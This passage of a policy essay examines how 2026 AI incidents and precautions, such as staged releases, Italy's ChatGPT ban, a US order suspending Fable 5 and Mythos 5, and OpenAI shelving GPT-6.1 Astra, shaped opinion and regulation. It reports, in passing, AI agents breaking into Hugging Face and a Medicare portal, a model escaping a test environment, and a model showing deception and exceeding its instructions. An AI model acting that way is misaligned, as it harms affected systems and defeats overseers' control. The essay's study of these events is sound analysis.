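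This is the best evidence that the incident could change minds, but Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or any scores, and it was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI dehumanises them, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film. Some of the improvement may come from those edits.

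Engagious also told participants the story of the break-in only as a warning, or in the terms of Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments, as a disaster that almost happened. It tested an optimistic script from the other side, but that script promised advances in health, food production and the economy, and participants disbelieved much of it. A stronger opposing script would have discussed the break-in itself and quoted the researchers who called it noisy and stoppable.

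In the first round, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. The break-in made catastrophe seem more plausible to people who mostly already supported these measures.

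The focus groups may also explain why the national polls hardly moved, since an event can't change the mind of someone who hasn't heard of it. Suppose one in five Americans knew the details by September, and the share expecting more harm than good rose by 20 points among them. The national figure would rise by only 4 points, so Quinnipiac's two polls could easily miss even a strong effect on the people who knew.

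By late September many more people had heard some news about AI, though perhaps not about the break-in. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that number would be a large audience. Pollsters could have learned more by asking respondents whether they had heard of the break-in and comparing those who had with those who hadn't. Even then, a difference between the groups might exist because people who follow AI news were more worried to begin with.

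### Can warnings do the same without an incident?

Warnings alone can sometimes work, even though the focus groups might suggest otherwise. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. At first only 5% chose robots or AI, but in 2023 the share jumped by 10 points (YouGov, 2023). No AI had escaped from a laboratory, but ChatGPT had become famous, and Altman, Amodei and other prominent figures had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

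In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms.

Warnings can therefore raise worry, but they may not make people act on it. People can worry about AI without considering it a priority. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. One would expect people who really believed this to rank AI higher, so many of them were probably expressing unease rather than a considered forecast.

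Distrust of AI companies may also help explain why the second script worked better. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and a cynic can take a warning from Altman or Amodei as advertising for a powerful product. People need less trust to believe in a break-in that embarrassed OpenAI, although OpenAI and Hugging Face still supplied most of the facts. This explanation is a guess, since Engagious didn't test the same warning from different speakers.

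### Support for rules was already high

In March, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In September, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The questions differed, so the March and September figures don't form a trend. But when three quarters of the public already want more regulation before an incident, polls can record only a limited increase afterwards.

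That limit can't explain why the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good stayed flat. In March, 45% did not expect this, so the share could still have risen a lot.

High support in these polls is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a measure that made them give something up. Almost nobody objects to "guardrails", because the word doesn't commit them to anything. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentioned slower development, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good while 13% thought it would be bad. Neither poll asked people to accept a specific loss, such as going without a tool they use at work. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About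 as many said the same about protecting workers, so even people who want strict rules may want them mainly to protect their jobs.

### Jobs, data centres and company leaders

Fear that AI would take jobs was growing well before the incidents. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that by June, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job because of AI. In Britain, one in three adults thought AI could put their job at risk, according to Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. More people worry about work than about rogue agents, and they hear about the threat to jobs from colleagues as well as from the news.

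Data centres provide the best evidence of how fast opinion can move when people expect to be harmed themselves. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose by 12 points in the four months between the two Annenberg waves. It rose among both Democrats (from 57% to 69%) and Republicans (from 39% to 54%), while the same people's expectations of AI's overall impact stayed flat. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% mentioned water. The growing concern about the environment that Pew found in October may have more to do with data centres than with anything OpenAI's agents did.

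The September polls are especially hard to interpret because they came just after Amodei, a famous AI executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September. CBS News polled from 16 to 18 September, Reuters/Ipsos from the 17th to the 20th, and YouGov in the United States from the 18th to the 21st. Any rise in worry that month could reflect his call as well as the incidents.

The incidents could still be part of the cause. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons, so a person who became worried after hearing him was responding indirectly to the break-in. The same is true of people who became worried after hearing politicians cite it. Gravestein (2026), in *the great misalignment*, reports that fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the hack showed an "imminent risk of substantial harm". Many people probably learned of the incident through statements like these, which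 included a judgment about what it meant. An estimate that removes the effect of leaders' statements would also remove part of the incident's effect.

### The gap between the parties

By September, AI had become an issue in the November midterm elections. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Hendrix cites a *Washington Post* report that Democrats "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack. Voters who knew little about AI could now take a position by following their party.

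The polls on the pace of AI are consistent with this. In the January Fox News poll, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, a gap of 10 points. In the three autumn polls that gave results by party, the gap was between 22 and 27 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, Republicans were again at 54%, while Democrats were at 76%. Democrats seem to have become more alarmed while Republicans hardly moved, but the questions differ so much that this is only tentative.

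Other polls found a wide gap between the parties before the break-in, but its size depended heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In the Annenberg survey, the gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the early summer. The parties were only 7 points apart in June on Pew's question about concern and excitement.

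If the gap did widen, that would be the opposite of what happened after ChatGPT's release, when Republican local officials moved towards Democrats on regulation. Party loyalty may also limit how much another incident changes opinion. Republicans may discount a break-in if they hear about it from someone they see as an opponent, whereas the conservatives in the focus groups heard about it without any mention of party. But Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

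### After the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The American motoring association AAA had been asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% in January 2019.

In these three surveys, one death appears to have raised fear by 10 points for at least nine months. But AAA had found 78% of drivers afraid in early 2017, slightly more than it found fifteen months later, after the Tempe death. Either fear fell during 2017 and the death reversed most of the improvement, or the late 2017 survey came out unusually low. Five days after the Tempe death, a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on also crashed in California and killed its driver, so even this case involves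 more than one incident.

AAA later began reporting people who were unsure as a separate group, so its recent figures are hard to compare with those from 2018. The share who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, though no accident in that period was as famous as the one in Tempe. In October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits. AAA's next survey, three months later, found that 66% were afraid. By early 2025 the figure was 61%.

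So fear of self-driving cars rose after one well-publicised accident and not after another, and its largest rise in recent years followed neither. People in several American cities can now ride in a driverless taxi and decide for themselves whether it frightens them, but nobody outside OpenAI could watch its agents at work in July. Most people's opinion of the next break-in will depend on who tells them about it.

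## How have AI precautions been judged after the event?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only its smallest version. Critics accused the company of spreading fear to get attention. The surge in machine-written propaganda that OpenAI worried about did not come that year, and people who think AI companies exaggerate still cite the episode. But by 2026 some developers were giving their strongest models to selected users first, and the US government had asked OpenAI to do the same.

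Only anecdotal evidence supports the common belief that early warnings about AI discredited later ones. If this were true, support for precautions should have fallen in years when it grew. Most recorded judgments of AI precautions come from commentators, and polls have mostly asked about proposals that had not yet taken effect.

| Precaution | Who decided | How long it lasted | Evidence of how people judged it |
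|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | The developer | Nine months | Comments by researchers |
| Six-month pause, 2023 | No laboratory adopted it | – | Polls taken soon after the proposal |
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | A national regulator | Four weeks | Comments, and studies of programmers' output |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The governor vetoed it | – | Polls before the veto, with conflicting results |
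| California's SB 53, 2025 | The state | In force since January 2026 | Companies' statements |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US government | 19 days | Comments by the company and journalists |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The developer | Final for that version | Commentary |

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and fill social media with abusive posts. It released four sizes of the model in stages, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 1.5 billion, and looked for misuse between releases. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports minimal evidence of misuse. It also gives other reasons for releasing the larger versions, including what the company had learned about beneficial uses.

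The precaution had only minor drawbacks. Outside researchers had to wait for the larger versions or build their own. In August 2019, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original. Their release is rare evidence of what would have happened without the precaution. Anyone could download a model much like the one OpenAI was still withholding, and no surge in fake news followed, so the last three months of waiting probably prevented very little harm.

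OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, which would be useful practice for more dangerous models even if GPT-2 was harmless. Later writers judged it mostly on those grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommends that outside auditors examine models during a staged release. It also suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that GPT-2's release sparked debate but that some experts still recommend staged release. Irene Solaiman, who wrote it, had led OpenAI's own report, so her assessment is not independent, and the Stanford recommendation is better evidence that staged release still had support after the mockery.

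Staged release can also fail in practice. In 2022, Stability AI, which makes image generators, at first let people use Stable Diffusion only on its servers. Someone leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient*.

### The pause that nobody took

The open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They feared a flood of propaganda, mass unemployment and, eventually, loss of control over civilisation. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, registered a new AI company the same month.

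The pause did not happen, and the six months it would have covered passed without a catastrophe. This is almost no evidence about whether the signatories were right, though sceptics can cite it to argue that the danger was imaginary. The signatories had not predicted a catastrophe by September 2023. They wanted time to write safety rules for systems that did not exist yet. The six months also did not show what the drawbacks of a pause would have been.

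Unlike most of these cases, the letter was the subject of polls. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the same month, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against. The gap between the two results again shows how much wording and method matter. Both polls measured support for a proposal, so they cannot show what people would have thought of a pause several months into it.

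### Italy switches ChatGPT off

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The order was an emergency measure, but it was meant to protect privacy rather than prevent a catastrophe.

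OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023 after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italians could therefore see what the ban had achieved, whether or not they thought it was worth the disruption. Few emergency measures end with such visible results. The Italian data protection authority had named specific faults and could lift the ban once OpenAI dealt with them, so it did not have to argue that the ban had prevented a disaster.

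In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tried to measure the harm done by Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared changes in Italy with changes in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. People also searched for and used tools to get around internet blocks more often.

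The first result may be less reliable than it looks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. After the ban, less experienced Italians briefly appeared to produce more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Any account of the ban's harm that quotes the 50% fall should therefore also mention this later study. Neither study covers a ban on AI tools in general, because programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

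Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost part of their daily routine, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the ChatGPT ban disproportionate. These comments don't show what most Italians thought, but the reaction of officials is easier to trace. European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. The Italian authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, so the first ban had evidently not made the authority too unpopular to order another.

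People could easily evade the ban, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a government switched off a system completely. Those who can quickly get around a block have less reason to resent it, but it also protects them less.

### California's two laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut such models down completely. The state could have sued developers if they neglected their duties and serious harm followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

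The polls on SB 1047 are almost useless as a verdict on the bill, because a voter who knew nothing about it could have supported it in one poll and opposed it in another in the same week. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% support after a question that stressed fines on small startups.

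Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It left out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown capability. The defeat of a costly measure did not discredit AI safety legislation as a whole in California, though the law that followed required much less.

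SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so there is little evidence to judge it by. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. If so, the law may have changed fairly little of what OpenAI does, and companies are unlikely to campaign against a rule that mostly requires them to document what they already do. Several of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require death or injury, so they would not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

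### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was another staged release. From April 2026 the company gave the model only to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It restricted access because the model could find security flaws in software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Unlike with GPT-2, outsiders could soon see that the ability was real. In a single update, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found in its Firefox browser. This makes the precaution much harder to mock, although it doesn't prove that criminals would otherwise have found the flaws first.

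In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards, and kept its sister model Mythos 5 restricted. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

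The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, known flaws, and it found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company considered the order disproportionate.

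Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let trusted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government then lifted the remaining restrictions, and users regained access from 1 July, according to Moon (2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

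This was the closest the United States had come to an emergency shutdown of AI, and the public has almost no evidence by which to judge it. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, complains that the government never explained the controls. He also points out that the Pentagon had earlier flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which allows the suspicion that the order was partly about something else. Decades after the Guadeloupe evacuation, researchers could use the monitoring data to work out how dangerous the volcano had looked, but nobody outside the government can do the same here. If officials had good evidence, they have not received credit for acting on it because they kept it secret.

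Support for federal oversight seems to have survived the order. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported on 20 July that large majorities wanted a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for AI systems. The report came less than three weeks after the order ended and a day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But respondents could want an agency and still think the order was a mistake, and many may never have heard of it. Anthropic, which bore most of the burden, called for binding limits on all developers that September.

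In late June the government also tried a gentler method, asking OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first and to let officials approve access customer by customer. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Critics had mocked OpenAI seven years earlier for choosing to restrict a release in a similar way.

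### OpenAI stops two of its own projects

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes a pause in frontier training efforts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) identifies the paused work as the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought OpenAI had stopped all training.

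On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and was too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The direct downsides were a delay and an awkward announcement on the eve of its annual developer conference.

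Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but thinks no private company should be making such decisions. He expected people to dismiss the announcement as a bid for attention from investors and the public. He replies that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. This is a good argument, since a company that only wanted attention could have issued a warning and sold the model anyway.

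It is harder to tell whether the model was dangerous enough to justify withholding it. Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Outsiders can't easily see why Astra met the standard for release and its successor didn't. But OpenAI still has the withheld model and could let independent testers examine it.

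### Washington and Canberra after the incidents

President Trump's public remarks on AI changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

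The summer's incidents are a poor explanation for his apparent change of mind. He had known about the Hugging Face attack for weeks when he used the word "hoax", and his November remarks came after both the industry's calls for a slowdown and the midterm elections. His administration's two strongest interventions, the Fable order and the GPT-5.6 request, were much stricter than his September remarks and date from June, before the public knew that any agents had escaped.

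Many voters share his concern about China. In a Politico poll reported by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. This is one of the few polls to mention a drawback of a precaution, and agreement largely disappeared when the drawback was included.

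Australia reacted more sharply to a smaller event. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. By the end of that month, ministers were considering compulsory reporting of such breaches in laws that would start in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026)). On 10 November they accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review.

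Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a new regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that neglect safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government would also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Judging by the proposals, ministers were at least as concerned about the months of silence as about the breach itself.

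None of this was law at the time of the announcement. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" it. Ministers also kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security. Australians may one day have to judge a strict law without knowing what the investigators found, as Americans have to with the Fable order.

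These reactions come from ministers and experts, and strong action by a government is not evidence that the public demanded it.

### Did early warnings discredit later ones?

People who distrust AI companies use old warnings to argue against new ones. They cite GPT-2, which was "too dangerous to release" and now looks like a toy, or the pause that never happened and apparently wasn't needed. Jackson expected the same response to GPT-6.1 Astra, and some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. This shows that sceptics find the examples useful, but not that GPT-2 changed their minds, since people who already thought the companies were exaggerating would cite the same examples.

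In the available surveys, support for AI precautions rose after failed warnings. AI researchers' support for safety research grew between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included the GPT-2 episode. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI also rose between 2025 and 2026, well after the six months named in the pause letter had passed quietly. These trends are hard to reconcile with a large cry-wolf effect, in which failed warnings reduce support for later precautions. A small effect is still possible, as it is for tornadoes, because support might have risen even faster without the failed warnings.

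The more confident a warning was, the more its failure should count against the sincerity of whoever gave it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be warning sincerely or to be advertising its products. If sincere warnings come true 10% of the time and advertising ones 1% of the time, one failed warning lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 48%, and five in a row lower it to 38%. If the observer instead expects sincere warnings to come true 90% of the time, one failure lowers the probability from 50% to 9%.

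OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was cautious. The company said that people might misuse the model, and it released more of it as evidence came in. Newspapers exaggerated this into a claim that the model was too dangerous for the public to have. Readers who remember only the headlines will judge the episode a much worse failure than it was.

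## What would a costly emergency measure on AI do to support for the next one?

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to pause or delay their own training. By late September OpenAI had halted training twice in three months and expected to do so again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In November Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

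These pauses were voluntary, and each covered one company. If a government stopped every large developer for months, the older cases suggest that public support for a second halt would change only a little. Support could change a lot if the first halt visibly hurt people, if officials kept their reasons secret, or if the parties divided over it. Companies and politicians would probably react more strongly than the public. These predictions are tentative because no country has tried such a halt.

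### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who want strict AI rules expect an incident to make those rules possible. They assume governments seldom act on forecasts and a real failure is harder to dismiss than an argument. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a fair precedent, since it ended a long deadlock in Congress. The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) asked whether the attack would finally bring regulation.

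On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* But *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) describes governments in late September as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The attack drew attention within days but led to few binding rules, roughly what Birkland's work on focusing events would predict for an event that does little visible damage.

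Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks waiting for such events is a mistake. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she argues that an event works as a warning only if it confirms something a person already knew would mean danger, the person recognises it quickly, and it points to a next step. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. In her scenario, hospitals first report power cuts or faulty updates, and much of the public has moved on before investigators find the cause.

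A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern on near misses. Gwern argues that by definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so it will tend to look clumsy or even funny, and people can always call it a minor bug.

Several findings fit Elmore's theory. Countries that reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima, and the experts who became more alarmed in July 2026 were already worried. The Engagious focus groups fit less well, because a short description of the Hugging Face attack alarmed conservatives and liberals alike, even though most participants had never heard of it. Elmore could reply that *Terminator* had prepared them, but the theory can't be proved wrong if everyone who is persuaded by an event is assumed to have been prepared. To test it, researchers would have to measure how prepared people are before an incident and see whether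 that predicts who changes their mind.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers a different explanation, based on incidents that got little attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported, deep inside a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The essay suggests that the July attack drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered. It also concedes that OpenAI's model had found a previously unknown software flaw, which made the attack more serious than some others, so presentation may not be the main reason.

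Even a clear disaster could lead to the wrong measure. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not fail clumsily first, so any survivable disaster will come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could argue that they must hurry to build defences. The essay cites the attack of September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attack, because some officials already wanted to. This supports Elmore's view that preparation matters, but it also means that the best-prepared group may want a measure that has little to do with the cause of the disaster.

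#### Would researchers turn against safety?

Some writers on AI risk expect a disaster to make matters worse. They assume that frightened politicians will write poor rules, that the rules will mostly slow developers who were already careful, and that researchers will blame the people who had warned them. Researchers would then resist the next precaution, even a good one.

Biologists have been through something similar. In July 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules the following February. No accident followed, and the US government relaxed its own rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the original request, soon dismissed the fears behind it. In January 2012 flu researchers nevertheless agreed to stop experiments that made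 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider range of such experiments for three years. By then, some researchers had organised to defend this work.

One halt that ended uneventfully didn't prevent another, although the second came almost forty years later and involved different people. Resistance was better organised when the government was the one considering a halt. That fits the research on reactance, but these are only three cases.

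Researchers do not appear to have revolted in response to the AI incidents of 2026. Amodei joined the employees who signed the July petition, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). When he called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had publicly opposed slowing down. But nobody had forced the researchers to stop anything, so the prediction of a backlash among them is still untested.

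#### Are past accidents the wrong comparison?

Another argument is that the history of accidents can't guide us because the first grave AI failure might cause human extinction. People could change their minds about nuclear power after Chernobyl, but nobody would be left to change their mind about AI. People who make this argument can still be hopeful, because they expect politicians who understand that their own lives are at stake to act in advance, as they would against a hostile army.

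The point about extinction is right, but the older cases are still useful for smaller incidents, which have already happened. The hope is harder to defend, because American leaders took the danger of an atomic bomb seriously before anyone had built one, and responded by building it first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish such weapons but could not agree on how. Understanding a danger can therefore speed up a race. Many Americans who tell pollsters that AI could cause extinction also rank other issues far higher, so they may not push politicians to act in advance.

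In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses game theory to explain why a race might continue even if everyone understood the danger. In the model, two players compete for a prize that goes only to whoever deploys a powerful AI first, but both suffer if it causes a catastrophe. A player who expects the rival to deploy anyway can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting.

As a simplified example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The player who deploys first can expect 80 − 200 = −120, and the other can expect −200, so going first is better by 80. If each player lost 10,000 instead, the figures would be −1,920 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 80 because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both players.

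Tan concludes that a limited disaster won't slow the race, because it doesn't change who gets the prize. Legal liability for whoever deploys unsafely could slow it, and so could requiring the winner to share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give the loser half the prize, each player's expected payoff would be −160 and neither would gain by going first.

The model assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless and that coming second is worth nothing. If one side's halt persuaded the other to stop too, both would get 0, which is better than any of these results. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players who choose before the race starts can settle on mutual restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down in 2026 while acknowledging that they would lose ground to competitors. Either the companies don't believe that the winner will take everything, or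 their pauses were too small to jeopardize their chances of winning.

### A 90-day halt

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital network for two days and several patients die. The government orders every developer in the country to stop training models above a certain size for 90 days. Products already on sale stay available.

This is stricter than anything the companies have proposed for themselves. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), Amodei has suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days, but only before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable.

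The government would probably not lose support in the first days, since European governments lost none when their lockdowns began. It is less clear how many people would support the halt itself. In the September 2026 polls, many more Americans wanted companies to slow down than to stop. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll in which 45% opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35% supported it. But the poll was about the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic loosen its limits, so some people may have opposed using those laws because they wanted more caution.

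| What follows the halt | Public support for another halt | Experts | Industry | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further happens | Hardly changes | Hardly change | Accepts another if the first bound everyone | Fairly good for experts, weak for the others |
| Harm occurs anyway | Falls for this measure, rises for stricter ones | Supporters call it too narrow, sceptics useless | Argues that it delayed defences | Moderate for the public, weak for industry |
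| A rival country gains | Falls, mostly among Republicans | Divide over how much the halt mattered | Falls sharply | Weak: one poll and one partial precedent |
| The government extends it | Divides by party | Depends on the reasons given | Falls, except perhaps among the leaders | Weak |

#### Nothing further happens

Ninety days without a serious incident would be very weak evidence that the halt worked. Suppose such incidents happen once every two years on average. Even if the halt did nothing, there would be an 88% chance of no incident in those 90 days. Someone who initially thought the halt was equally likely to do nothing or to prevent every such incident should raise their estimate that it works from 50% to only 53%. With a real halt the evidence would be even weaker, because the models already in use could still cause harm.

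Experts would probably keep their views. The specialists Tetlock studied kept their theories even after their forecasts had clearly failed, and a quarter without incidents wouldn't prove any expert wrong. The public would have little reason to change either. Y2K suggests that people would joke about the halt rather than campaign against the next one, as long as they hadn't lost much by it.

A halt that caused little disruption could make another one slightly easier. Companies would have predicted serious damage, and if it didn't appear, some opponents might relax, as drivers in Stockholm did. This is a guess, because most people would have no direct experience of the halt to learn from.

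#### Harm occurs anyway

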